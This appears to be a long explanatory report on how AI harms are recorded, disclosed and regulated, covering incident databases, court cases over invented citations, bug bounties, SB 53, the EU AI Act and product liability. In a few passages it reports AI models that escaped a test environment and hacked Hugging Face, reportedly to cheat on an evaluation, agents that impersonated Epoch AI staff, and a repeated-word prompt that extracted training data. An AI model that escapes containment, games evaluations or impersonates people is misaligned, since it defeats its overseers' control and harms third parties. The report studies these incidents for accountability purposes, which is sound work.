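Officials have given the press three explanations for the strike: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. All three could be true, but outdated intelligence has the most support. It appears in the preliminary finding, in Bloomberg's account and in Albergotti's. The experts in Albergotti's account say that Central Command would have removed the site from the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

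The people who planned the strike may never have seen the 2019 note, in which case "ignored warnings" is the wrong description of it. A log of who opened the note, and when, would show whether anyone involved in the planning knew about it. If someone did, the investigators would have to explain why the strike still went ahead. If nobody did, connecting the two databases might have prevented the deaths.

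It is less clear what part AI played. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the list, and he argues that AI would probably have avoided their mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg say that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Both accounts could be right if people made the original error and others missed it because they trusted the software to catch it. GZERO Media calls this automation bias, the tendency to trust a fast, confident system more than a slow, sceptical person.

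Comparing Minab with other targets would help separate these causes. The investigators could take several hundred sites with outdated entries and compare how many of the errors reviewers caught with and without Maven. If reviewers using Maven spent less time on each site and missed more errors, over-reliance would be a good explanation. If they missed just as many when working by hand, the data and the staff cuts would matter more. The investigators could also give the same version of Claude the same documents many times, with and without the 2019 note, and see whether its summaries mentioned the school.

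Speed could be a separate cause. Suppose checking a target by hand takes two hours and software reduces this to ten minutes. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 167 hours instead of 2,000. The military could spend another half hour per target looking at recent satellite images and still finish in 667 hours. If it instead used all the saved time to strike more targets, the fault would lie largely with that choice, even if the software worked perfectly.

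The American military made grave targeting errors before it had Claude. According to Lawfare, a strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, and another in 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. AI could make each strike safer and still increase the number of errors. If it halved the error rate while the military carried out three times as many strikes, there would be 50% more errors. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because without checks "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse".

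### Why the Pentagon keeps the findings secret

Some of the reasons for secrecy are strong. The war was still going on in late November, and a full report could reveal which sites the US watches, how recent its images are and what makes Maven reject a target. An enemy that knew what makes Maven reject a target could protect a barracks by painting a playground on its roof. Witnesses may also speak more openly if they don't expect their words to be published, which is partly why NASA removes pilots' names from safety reports.

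None of this explains why a nearly finished report should wait for an election. The Pentagon could also publish the causes without the intelligence behind them, or brief cleared engineers at Palantir and Anthropic privately. Leaks have already made many of the damaging details public, so Iran can read about the unconnected databases. But a developer trying to improve its model still lacks the exact instructions and answers. A defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA.

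### Businesses that don't let developers keep logs

Some commercial customers also keep their conversations from the developer. A bank or hospital that handles confidential records may insist on a "zero data retention" contract, under which the developer's servers process each request and then discard the text. If the model gives a doctor a bad summary, the developer can't look it up later.

But the developer still runs the model, so it knows which version the customer used. It can usually count requests, measure the length of the answers and see technical errors. If the contract allows, an automatic filter can check the text as it passes through and keep only a tally of what it found. The hospital can also save a copy of the bad summary, remove the patient's name and send it to the developer, which is much easier than getting a military file declassified.

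These figures could help a developer notice that a faulty update had suddenly shortened answers or caused more requests to fail, but not that a fluent summary of normal length had left out the one document that mattered.

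## What public records of AI incidents capture

A developer that can't search its own logs can still read about a harm if somebody has described it in public. Several organisations collect such accounts. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that aviation inspired one of these collections, the AI Incident Database, and that its founder wanted product managers, risk officers and engineers to use it. Pilots who write to NASA's reporting system describe what they witnessed from the cockpit, but most of the material in the AI records comes from journalists, lawyers and judges.

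### Three ways into the record

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit published sources and on editors to review them. The OECD's monitor uses software to scan the news. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a list of court decisions about material that AI fabricated.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Charlotin's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets an event in | A published source and an editor's approval | News coverage and a language model's classification | A decision by a court or tribunal |
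| Size in late 2026 | Incident numbers up to 1828 (November 16) | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 12) | 2,184 cases (October 10) |
| Developer | Yes | No field in the published entries | No, only the AI tool |
| Deployer | Yes | No field in the published entries | The party that used the AI |
| Model version | No separate field | No field in the published entries | No |

The AI Incident Database has the most detailed rules. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm beyond ordinary inconvenience and at least one adequate source. They also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a source doesn't name the developer, editors must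 not guess who it is.

These rules would treat the harms in the earlier cases very differently:

- The Minab strike is Incident 1492. Its title says that a "purportedly AI-enabled" targeting system was reportedly implicated.
- The lawsuit over Eightfold's scoring of job applicants is behind Incident 1575.
- A security flaw that nobody has exploited is normally an "issue", which editors keep apart from incidents. Most of the flaws that AI writes into software would start out in this category.
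- A statistical gap like the one in pymetrics' recommendations is also an issue until someone identifies particular events behind it.
- Degraded answers, such as those from Claude in August 2025, don't count unless they had some serious consequence.

An archive of every bad answer would be useless, so the editors need some threshold for inclusion. But the threshold makes it harder to get harms without an obvious event recorded, and these harms are already hard to notice.

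The OECD monitor casts a much wider net. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* described the process in 2025:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor examines the roughly 1,000 groups a day that concern AI.
2. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, where harm occurred, or hazards, where it plausibly could.
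3. The models also label each article, and the commonest label among the articles decides how the monitor classifies the event.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as the country, industry and type of harm, using three of the articles.
5. The software compares the new event with similar ones already in the monitor and merges any that match.

The monitor adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to form a separate event, which is a problem when a lawsuit brings a harm back into the news months later.

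Some classifications in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* are odd. The hazards listed for November 9 and 10, 2026 include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts and a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years. One summary describes AI-assisted attacks in Hyderabad as "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the explanation beneath it classifies the story as a hazard because no harm had been reported. An entry about Claude deleting a law professor's lecture notes counts as an incident, although he got them back.

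So the figure of 18,935 isn't a count of harms. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the monitor's reports for actual harm, removed those that duplicated two other databases, and were left with 6,129 incidents since 2016.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a good place to test how much a public record can capture, because invented citations are unusually easy to detect. A lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, it makes up a case with a plausible name, and the lawyer puts the case in a brief without looking it up. The opposing lawyer has every reason to check it, and so does the judge. Either can discover in a few minutes that the case doesn't exist. (A real case that the chatbot has misdescribed takes longer, because someone has to read it.)

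In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name was on a fake opinion.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, apart from a few cases in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Its total rose from 1,455 on May 17, 2026 to 2,184 on October 10, an average of about five cases added a day.

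Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12 and counted 1,492 American entries. Lawyers were involved in 587 of them. For these, the column for the AI tool contained:

| Entry for the AI tool | Number | Share of 587 |
|---|---|---|
| "Implied" | 321 | 55% |
| "Unidentified" | 145 | 25% |
| A named tool | 117 | 20% |

The remaining four entries don't fit these groups. About 57 of the 117 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 14 mention Claude. Another 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, which may run on another company's model.

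The database has no column for the model's version, so nobody can calculate from these counts how many entries give one. The share can't be higher than the 20% that name a tool, and it is probably far lower. Two of the earliest entries, including *Mata*, name the tool only as "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) also found that no particular language model was identified in most incidents up to mid-December 2025.

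Court records can omit which model produced an error, a serious loss of information when the court has examined that error in public. A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its contents whatever software she used, so the court can rule without knowing which model generated the fake case. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 without establishing which of her research tools had produced the errors.

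The penalties fall on the people who filed the documents. Among the entries involving American lawyers, 158 record a sum above $1, including fines and the other side's legal fees. The median is $3,000 and the maximum is $110,204.38. Vaquill counted 116 entries marked as professional sanctions, and one of the orders it describes suspended lawyers from practising before the court for six months. Another 885 American entries concern people who represented themselves.

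None of the orders that Vaquill describes penalised the developer of a tool. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a research assistant that Westlaw sells to lawyers. The court warned that the risk of errors remained even with tools from trusted legal suppliers. That warning is reasonable, since lawyers can look a case up before citing it. But years of such orders have put much more direct pressure on lawyers to check citations than on developers to make their models invent fewer cases. This largely fits Perrow's view that operators usually get the blame for accidents.

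Developers may still lose customers, or read the orders and improve their products, but the database can't show whether they do. An engineer who wanted to reproduce one of these errors would have the fake citation, but usually not the prompt or the model version.

### Why the counts are not rates

The number of American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. This is probably because more lawyers were using models and more judges were looking for invented cases. It would be very surprising if models had become 15 times as likely to invent a case.

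Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate the three things that any such count mixes together:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose that use of a chatbot doubles, the harm per use halves, and journalists become three times as likely to report each harm. The number of recorded incidents triples (2 × ½ × 3), although the total harm hasn't changed. Dividing by the amount of use doesn't correct for the increased reporting, so recorded incidents per use rise by half even though the harm per use has halved.

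Changes in press attention can also lower a count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, points out that more public interest in AI brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, but that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. A fall in the count might then reflect only reduced coverage.

Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May through July 2026, many of them from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of fake election videos had made him curious about the local press, so he worked backwards through earlier coverage. This preserved incidents that the rest of the world had mostly missed, but it doesn't suggest that Kosovo had an unusual number of them.

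A single record may also represent one person or many thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two records for 2024, which they estimated covered two cases, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 records described many cases each, including one based on figures OpenAI had published about its users, and these three probably account for most of the increase in estimated cases.

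The proposed remedy begins with a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the change in harm and the change in use separately. If experts can't agree, or their plausible range is wider than a factor of 100, the analyst must give no answer. That is frustrating, but it is better for a regulator than a trend that mostly reflects news coverage.

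### What the editors found hard to classify

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and describes those that were hard to record. One was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use, and it is hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The editors could have recorded one incident or a separate one for each family, and either choice would have distorted a count of incidents.

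If a translation program makes the same sexist error for thousands of people, recording each case separately would swamp the database. The editors call such repeats "variants", meaning distinct incidents that involve the same system and have similar causes and harms. Variants can be hard to identify, though. Press reports of car crashes, for example, often lack the technical details that would show whether two crashes had the same cause.

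Some harms have no single victim or place. Influence campaigns spread across countries and keep changing, so an editor has to decide where one ends and the next begins. Paeth and colleagues also discuss a record about YouTube, which allegedly recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed, though the effect on an election could be serious. The editors include such cases but admit that these are the hardest to compare with others.

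The editors often also don't know which model was involved, how it was set up or how many people it affected. The developer may know more, but a customer can change the system, and the logs may be incomplete. It may be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI, as in the suicide cases. One of the classification schemes used with the database therefore marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". At the time of the review, volunteers and researchers had applied that scheme to only 188 incidents.

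### Who and what is missing

Coverage is geographically uneven. Between February 2020 and July 2026, African countries accounted for about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% in the AI Incident Database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*. Most of those incidents involved deepfakes, scams and other false information. Newspapers and fact-checkers are likely to find these kinds of harm, but people in Africa surely suffer other kinds too.

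Slow harms are also under-represented. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and warned that growing dependence on a chatbot, or gradual damage to a child's emotional life, seldom produces an event that anyone reports. Every account came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child. This is a strong example of Perrow's point about powerless victims, since the children depended entirely on adults to notice and speak for them.

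Companies contribute very little to the record. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them. They also compared 1,901 of the incidents with the risks the companies had described to investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In half of these cases, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

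The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to things like public information and democratic processes. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the type of risk involved in an incident where its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Companies have to tell investors about risks to the business, and a harm may never become a business risk if nobody can sue over it.

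If anything, the 50% figure makes the companies' disclosure look better than it was, because the researchers counted quite general warnings as disclosure. Language models did most of the classification, but they agreed closely with human coders on samples of 100. The study covers only public filings, so it doesn't show what the companies' engineers know.

Public databases contain even less technical evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what an investigator needs when an AI agent does something harmful: logs of its activity, details of the system and information about the tools it could use. The databases lack these because the news articles they draw on don't include them. Developers and deployers can collect them, but outsiders can't check an analysis that stays inside the company. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes a separate record that has required fields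 for how an agent failed and marks any missing details as missing.

Even an expert victim may not be able to report which model was involved or who developed it. Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database concerns AI agents that tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during another company's safety tests. Epoch AI knew who had run the agents and had been told that the agents were publicly available models. It still didn't name the models or their developers in its report, because it couldn't verify which were involved and didn't want to blame the wrong ones.

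### Reports sent straight to developers

No one is required to send entries in these databases to the developer. Someone who finds a fault can instead report it privately to the company, allow time for a fix, and then publish, as security researchers have long done with ordinary software. This method suits faults that haven't yet hurt anyone, which the AI Incident Database mostly doesn't record as incidents.

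Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed adapting this practice to AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Their plan has three parts:

- Researchers would use a standard report that identifies the system and its version, describes the flaw and helps the company reproduce it.
- Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. Testing a model's safeguards can break its terms of service, so without this protection, a researcher risks her account or a lawsuit by admitting what she did.
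- A shared system would pass each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw.

The standard form would collect the details that the court database lacks. If 117 lawyers had supplied the prompt, the date and the version along with the name of the tool, developers could have tried to reproduce 117 errors. The legal protection resembles the FAA's for pilots, although a researcher who finds a flaw usually didn't cause it.

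Coordination is probably the most valuable part of the plan. Most of the models in Veracode's tests wrote code that was open to log injection, so a researcher who reported this weakness to only one company would have left the others' customers exposed. Similarly, the airline whose crew narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles in 1974 warned only its own pilots. Sharing is also risky, because attackers can use a description of an unfixed flaw, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

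Parts of what the proposal called for already existed when it came out. OpenAI had run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults, since 2023, but at first it did not cover harmful or false answers from the model. In 2024 Anthropic began paying invited researchers who found general ways around its models' safeguards. These programmes cover the flaws a company has decided to ask about. A bounty for bypassing safeguards on weapons, for instance, gives nobody a reason to report that a model rates older job applicants lower.

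There is some evidence that outside reports can change a system. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on independent auditors who published how much AI systems' error rates differed between groups of people. The providers later narrowed those gaps. Publishing the results by company made it easy to see which companies had improved, and the auditors could repeat the test.

Private reports can also lead developers to act. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published in late November. ChatGPT soon began refusing such requests. The researchers had warned that blocking one trick doesn't remove what a model has memorised, so it is less clear whether their report led to changes in the model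 itself.

In both cases, experts could name the system and reproduce the failure on demand. A rejected job applicant can't do that, and neither can a family with six months of a dead son's conversations, because nobody can rerun those months to see whether they would end differently. The users who helped Anthropic by submitting faulty conversations were often programmers complaining about code. For most other harms, someone would first have to turn the victim's account into a report an engineer could test, and neither the incident databases nor the bounty programmes pay anyone to do that.

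## Laws that require incident reports or ease proof of harm

Incident databases and bounty programmes rely on voluntary reports. Governments can require developers to report certain harms, or make it easier for victims to win compensation. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

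| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | The Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | August 2, 2025 |
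| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harms | In practice, December 2, 2027 for hiring software |

### State laws in America

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

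- Someone steals, changes or gets unauthorised access to the model's weights, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage, after the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
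- People lose control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and materially increases the catastrophic risk.

Because the law counts deaths from a "single incident", a developer would have to report a model that helped to kill 51 people in one attack. But if a fault contributed to 500 suicides in 500 homes, the developer could argue that these were 500 incidents with one death each. A suicide after a conversation also doesn't fit the behaviours listed in the law. So the law is least likely to cover the scattered harms that Perrow thought an industry would ignore.

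Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal provided by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The law requires the form to ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't require a question about the model's version. The state must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

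A less noticed clause of SB 53 requires developers to publish, with each new frontier model, a way for people to contact them. That could help a victim who doesn't know where to write, although the law doesn't require the developer to answer.

California exempts the reports from public records requests. It may share them with other parts of government, but it has no duty to warn other developers whose models might have the same fault. From January 1, 2027, it must give the governor and the legislature a yearly summary of the reports, anonymised and combined. Until the first summary appears, the public can't tell how many reports the state has received. A summary that leaves out the developer, the model and the circumstances would be much less useful to engineers than NASA's alerts are to airlines.

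SB 53 faced an early test in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. The state said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

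OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face hack, but it would not help a rejected job applicant or a family like Adam Raine's.

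California may go further. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced proposals that include expanded incident reporting, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California needs enough information about serious incidents, and that how it sorts the reports will shape how it manages risk for years.

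Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments brought it into line with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, gives the deadline as 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's financial regulator can also write more detailed rules. Victims can't sue under the act, according to IRMI, which publishes information on risk and insurance.

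Illinois also defines incidents mainly as stolen weights, catastrophes and models that deceive their developers, judging by KPMG's comparison of the three laws. Even a company that reports to all three states would therefore report only a narrow set of emergencies.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a self-regulatory framework. Its best-publicised commitments concern internal safety teams and outside auditors, and it is unclear whether it covers incident reports. Even if it does, it carries no statutory penalty for a company that fails to report a harm.

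### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU has a much broader definition of a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

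One death is enough, but companies have complained that many of the terms are vague, and "indirectly" is especially hard to apply when a person has read thousands of a chatbot's messages.

The EU AI Act places the first duty to report on providers, its term for the companies that put AI systems or models on the market. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. This requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed the main rules on high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys.

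Once these rules apply, they should improve the feedback channel in several ways. Employers will have to tell applicants that they use a high-risk system, so applicants will at least know that software was involved. Employers will also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Six months would have been too short for Derek Mobley, who sued more than five years after his first applications. A deployer that identifies a serious incident will have to inform the provider immediately, and the provider will have to run a monitoring programme that collects information about the system's performance after sale.

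For hiring software, though, the provider is usually the vendor. If the vendor built its tool on another company's language model, the act doesn't expressly require the vendor to tell that company about the incident, so the model's developer may still not hear about it.

Article 55 applies directly to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must track serious incidents and report them along with possible corrections. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The Commission has published a reporting form for these models, dated November 4, 2025, according to the accounting network RSM.

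The details are in a Code of Practice that most large Western developers signed in 2025, though Meta refused. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or fundamental rights. They update the report every four weeks until they resolve the incident. The report identifies the model, describes the chain of events, analyses the cause, and includes any related near misses that the company's monitoring has found.

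The code also asks developers to look for incidents in the news, on social media and in incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report them. These measures may be more valuable than the deadlines. A developer whose lawyers want to be sure it hasn't missed a reportable death has a reason to employ somebody to search for incidents.

Neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind a court. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes them as the most authoritative interpretation available until a court rules, and notes that the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

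### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

A person who trains someone else's model further could, in principle, take on a developer's duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a threshold so that small changes don't have this effect. The modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

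The number of calculations needed to train a language model is roughly six times its number of weights times the number of tokens it reads. Suppose that a model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

original training ≈ 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23

A hobbyist then trains it on 10 million tokens of his own:

modification ≈ 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17

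The threshold is one third of the computing power used to train the original model, or 2.4 × 10^23 calculations, which is about 500,000 times what the hobbyist used. To reach it, he would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens. If he can't find out how much computing power the original took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The lower of these is still about 70,000 times what he used.

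Merging or compressing models requires even less training, so the makers of nearly all derivatives on hosting sites, including deepfake add-ons, never become providers of general-purpose models. Anyone who crosses the threshold only has to document the modification, unless the result is a model with systemic risk.

There are good reasons to exempt hobbyists, such as a student who teaches a model to write in Welsh, from compliance work. But computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change to a model is, as the deepfake add-ons show, and the original developer often can't report the resulting harm either.

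Someone who builds a derivative model into a hiring tool and sells the tool can still be the provider of a high-risk system, regardless of the computing power used. The gap is widest for derivative models that people share freely and use at home.

### Which earlier harms the definitions cover

Each verdict below assumes that the law was fully in force where the harm occurred. The verdicts are interpretations of the laws' definitions, and only the one on Hugging Face in California comes from a public authority. New York's amended law would probably give the same results as California's.

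| Case | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | No. An update that praises bad ideas isn't one of the four kinds of incident. | Probably not, unless it seriously harmed somebody's health. |
| Claude's degraded answers | No. Bad code and wasted time don't count. | Probably not, unless a wrong answer led to serious harm. |
| Adam Raine's suicide | Probably not. It was one death, and a harmful reply isn't clearly a loss of control. | Probably yes, if the conversations contributed to his death even indirectly. |
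| Grok's sexual images | No. The harm wasn't bodily injury or billion-dollar damage. | Probably yes, as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. |
| Deepfakes from downloaded models | No, for the same reason. | Probably not. The base models are probably too small for Article 55, and the makers of add-ons aren't providers. |
| Biased hiring software | No. Losing a job opportunity isn't a bodily injury. | Yes, if it discriminated. The vendor would have to report it. |
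| A security flaw that nobody has exploited | No. No harm has happened yet. | No, for the same reason. |
| The strike on the school in Minab | Probably not. People reportedly approved the target, and the law excludes risks from lawful federal activity. | No. The act excludes systems used only for military purposes. |
| The Hugging Face hack | No, according to the state. | Arguable. The code lists serious cybersecurity breaches, but the act's own definition doesn't. |

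The hiring verdict has some support from Standard Intelligence, a compliance guide. It gives recruitment software that systematically discriminates by ethnicity or gender as an example of a serious incident. However, someone would first have to find the discrimination, and Bommasani and colleagues needed four million applications to do that.

California's column has no "yes" in it because the legislature deliberately chose a definition suited to early warning of catastrophes. Developers are therefore unlikely to learn much through SB 53 about the harms their products already cause.

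Even the EU's reporting requirement has a limited effect on what a developer knows. The deadline for a report runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. If OpenAI first learned of Adam Raine's death from the lawsuit on August 26, 2025, it would have had until September 5 to report it to the AI Office. These duties require the developer to inform the government, but in most of the earlier cases the information never reached the developer. They help the developer learn of harm only if they make it search harder, or if the government passes on what it has learned from others.

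### How liability can work when proof is hard

A lawsuit starts with the person who was hurt. It can make the developer aware of the harm and, if the victim wins, give the developer a financial reason to prevent similar harms. That reason is weak when few victims can prove their case.

Suppose a fault causes 100 harms worth $100,000 each, and correcting it would cost $1 million. The harms total $10 million, so the fault is well worth correcting. But if only three victims can prove what happened, the developer pays $300,000, which is less than the correction would cost. If easier rules of proof let 15 victims win, the developer pays $1.5 million, and correcting the fault would be cheaper.

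The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes proof easier in this way. Member states have to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The victim doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. She has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Several of the rules fit AI closely:

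- Software counts as a product, including software that runs on the company's own servers.
- A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the product was sound when it was first sold. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.
- If the victim presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
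- The court presumes that a defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

Under these rules, a family like the Raines could use the transcripts to make a plausible case and ask the court to make OpenAI disclose the model's version, its safety tests and the moderation scores. OpenAI could still argue that Adam's suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT, but it would need evidence for this if the court had presumed causation. A company that changed a model without announcing it couldn't defend itself by saying that the version it released a year earlier was safe.

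The directive also gives deployers a reason to trace a fault. In the pharmacy example, the customer could sue the software firm that made the app. If the fault lay in the language model, she could also sue its developer as the maker of a defective component. If the software firm paid her, it could try to recover the money from the developer, unless their contract ruled this out. To do so, it would need to know which snapshot of the model it had been using, and it would have to tell the developer about the fault, which it previously had no reason to do.

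The directive compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not for discrimination or a breach of privacy alone. A rejected applicant therefore gets no compensation, and a woman depicted in a deepfake would need to show that it had damaged her health. A developer ordered to disclose evidence also can't hand over a log it never kept.

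The directive leaves another gap by exempting free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds this software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteer who wrote it. A company that releases model weights for free isn't automatically exempt, because it may be doing so as part of its business. Courts will probably have to decide which releases count as commercial.

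The directive may also treat small derivatives differently than the AI Act does. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially can become its manufacturer under the directive. The test is whether the change creates or increases a danger, regardless of how much computing power it used. A person who sells access to a model after removing its safeguards could therefore be liable as a manufacturer, even if they used too little computing power to become a provider under the AI Act.

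### Dividing liability by market share

None of these rules helps a victim who can't say whose model was involved. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Years later, daughters of women who had taken it developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and Sindell couldn't find out which one had supplied her mother. She belonged to the class of victims Perrow called future generations.

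Ordinarily she would have lost, because a plaintiff has to identify the company that harmed her. The court instead let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took. For example, if the court awarded $1 million and she had sued companies with 40%, 30% and 20% of the market, they would pay $400,000, $300,000 and $200,000. California's courts later confirmed that the companies wouldn't have to cover the remaining $100,000.

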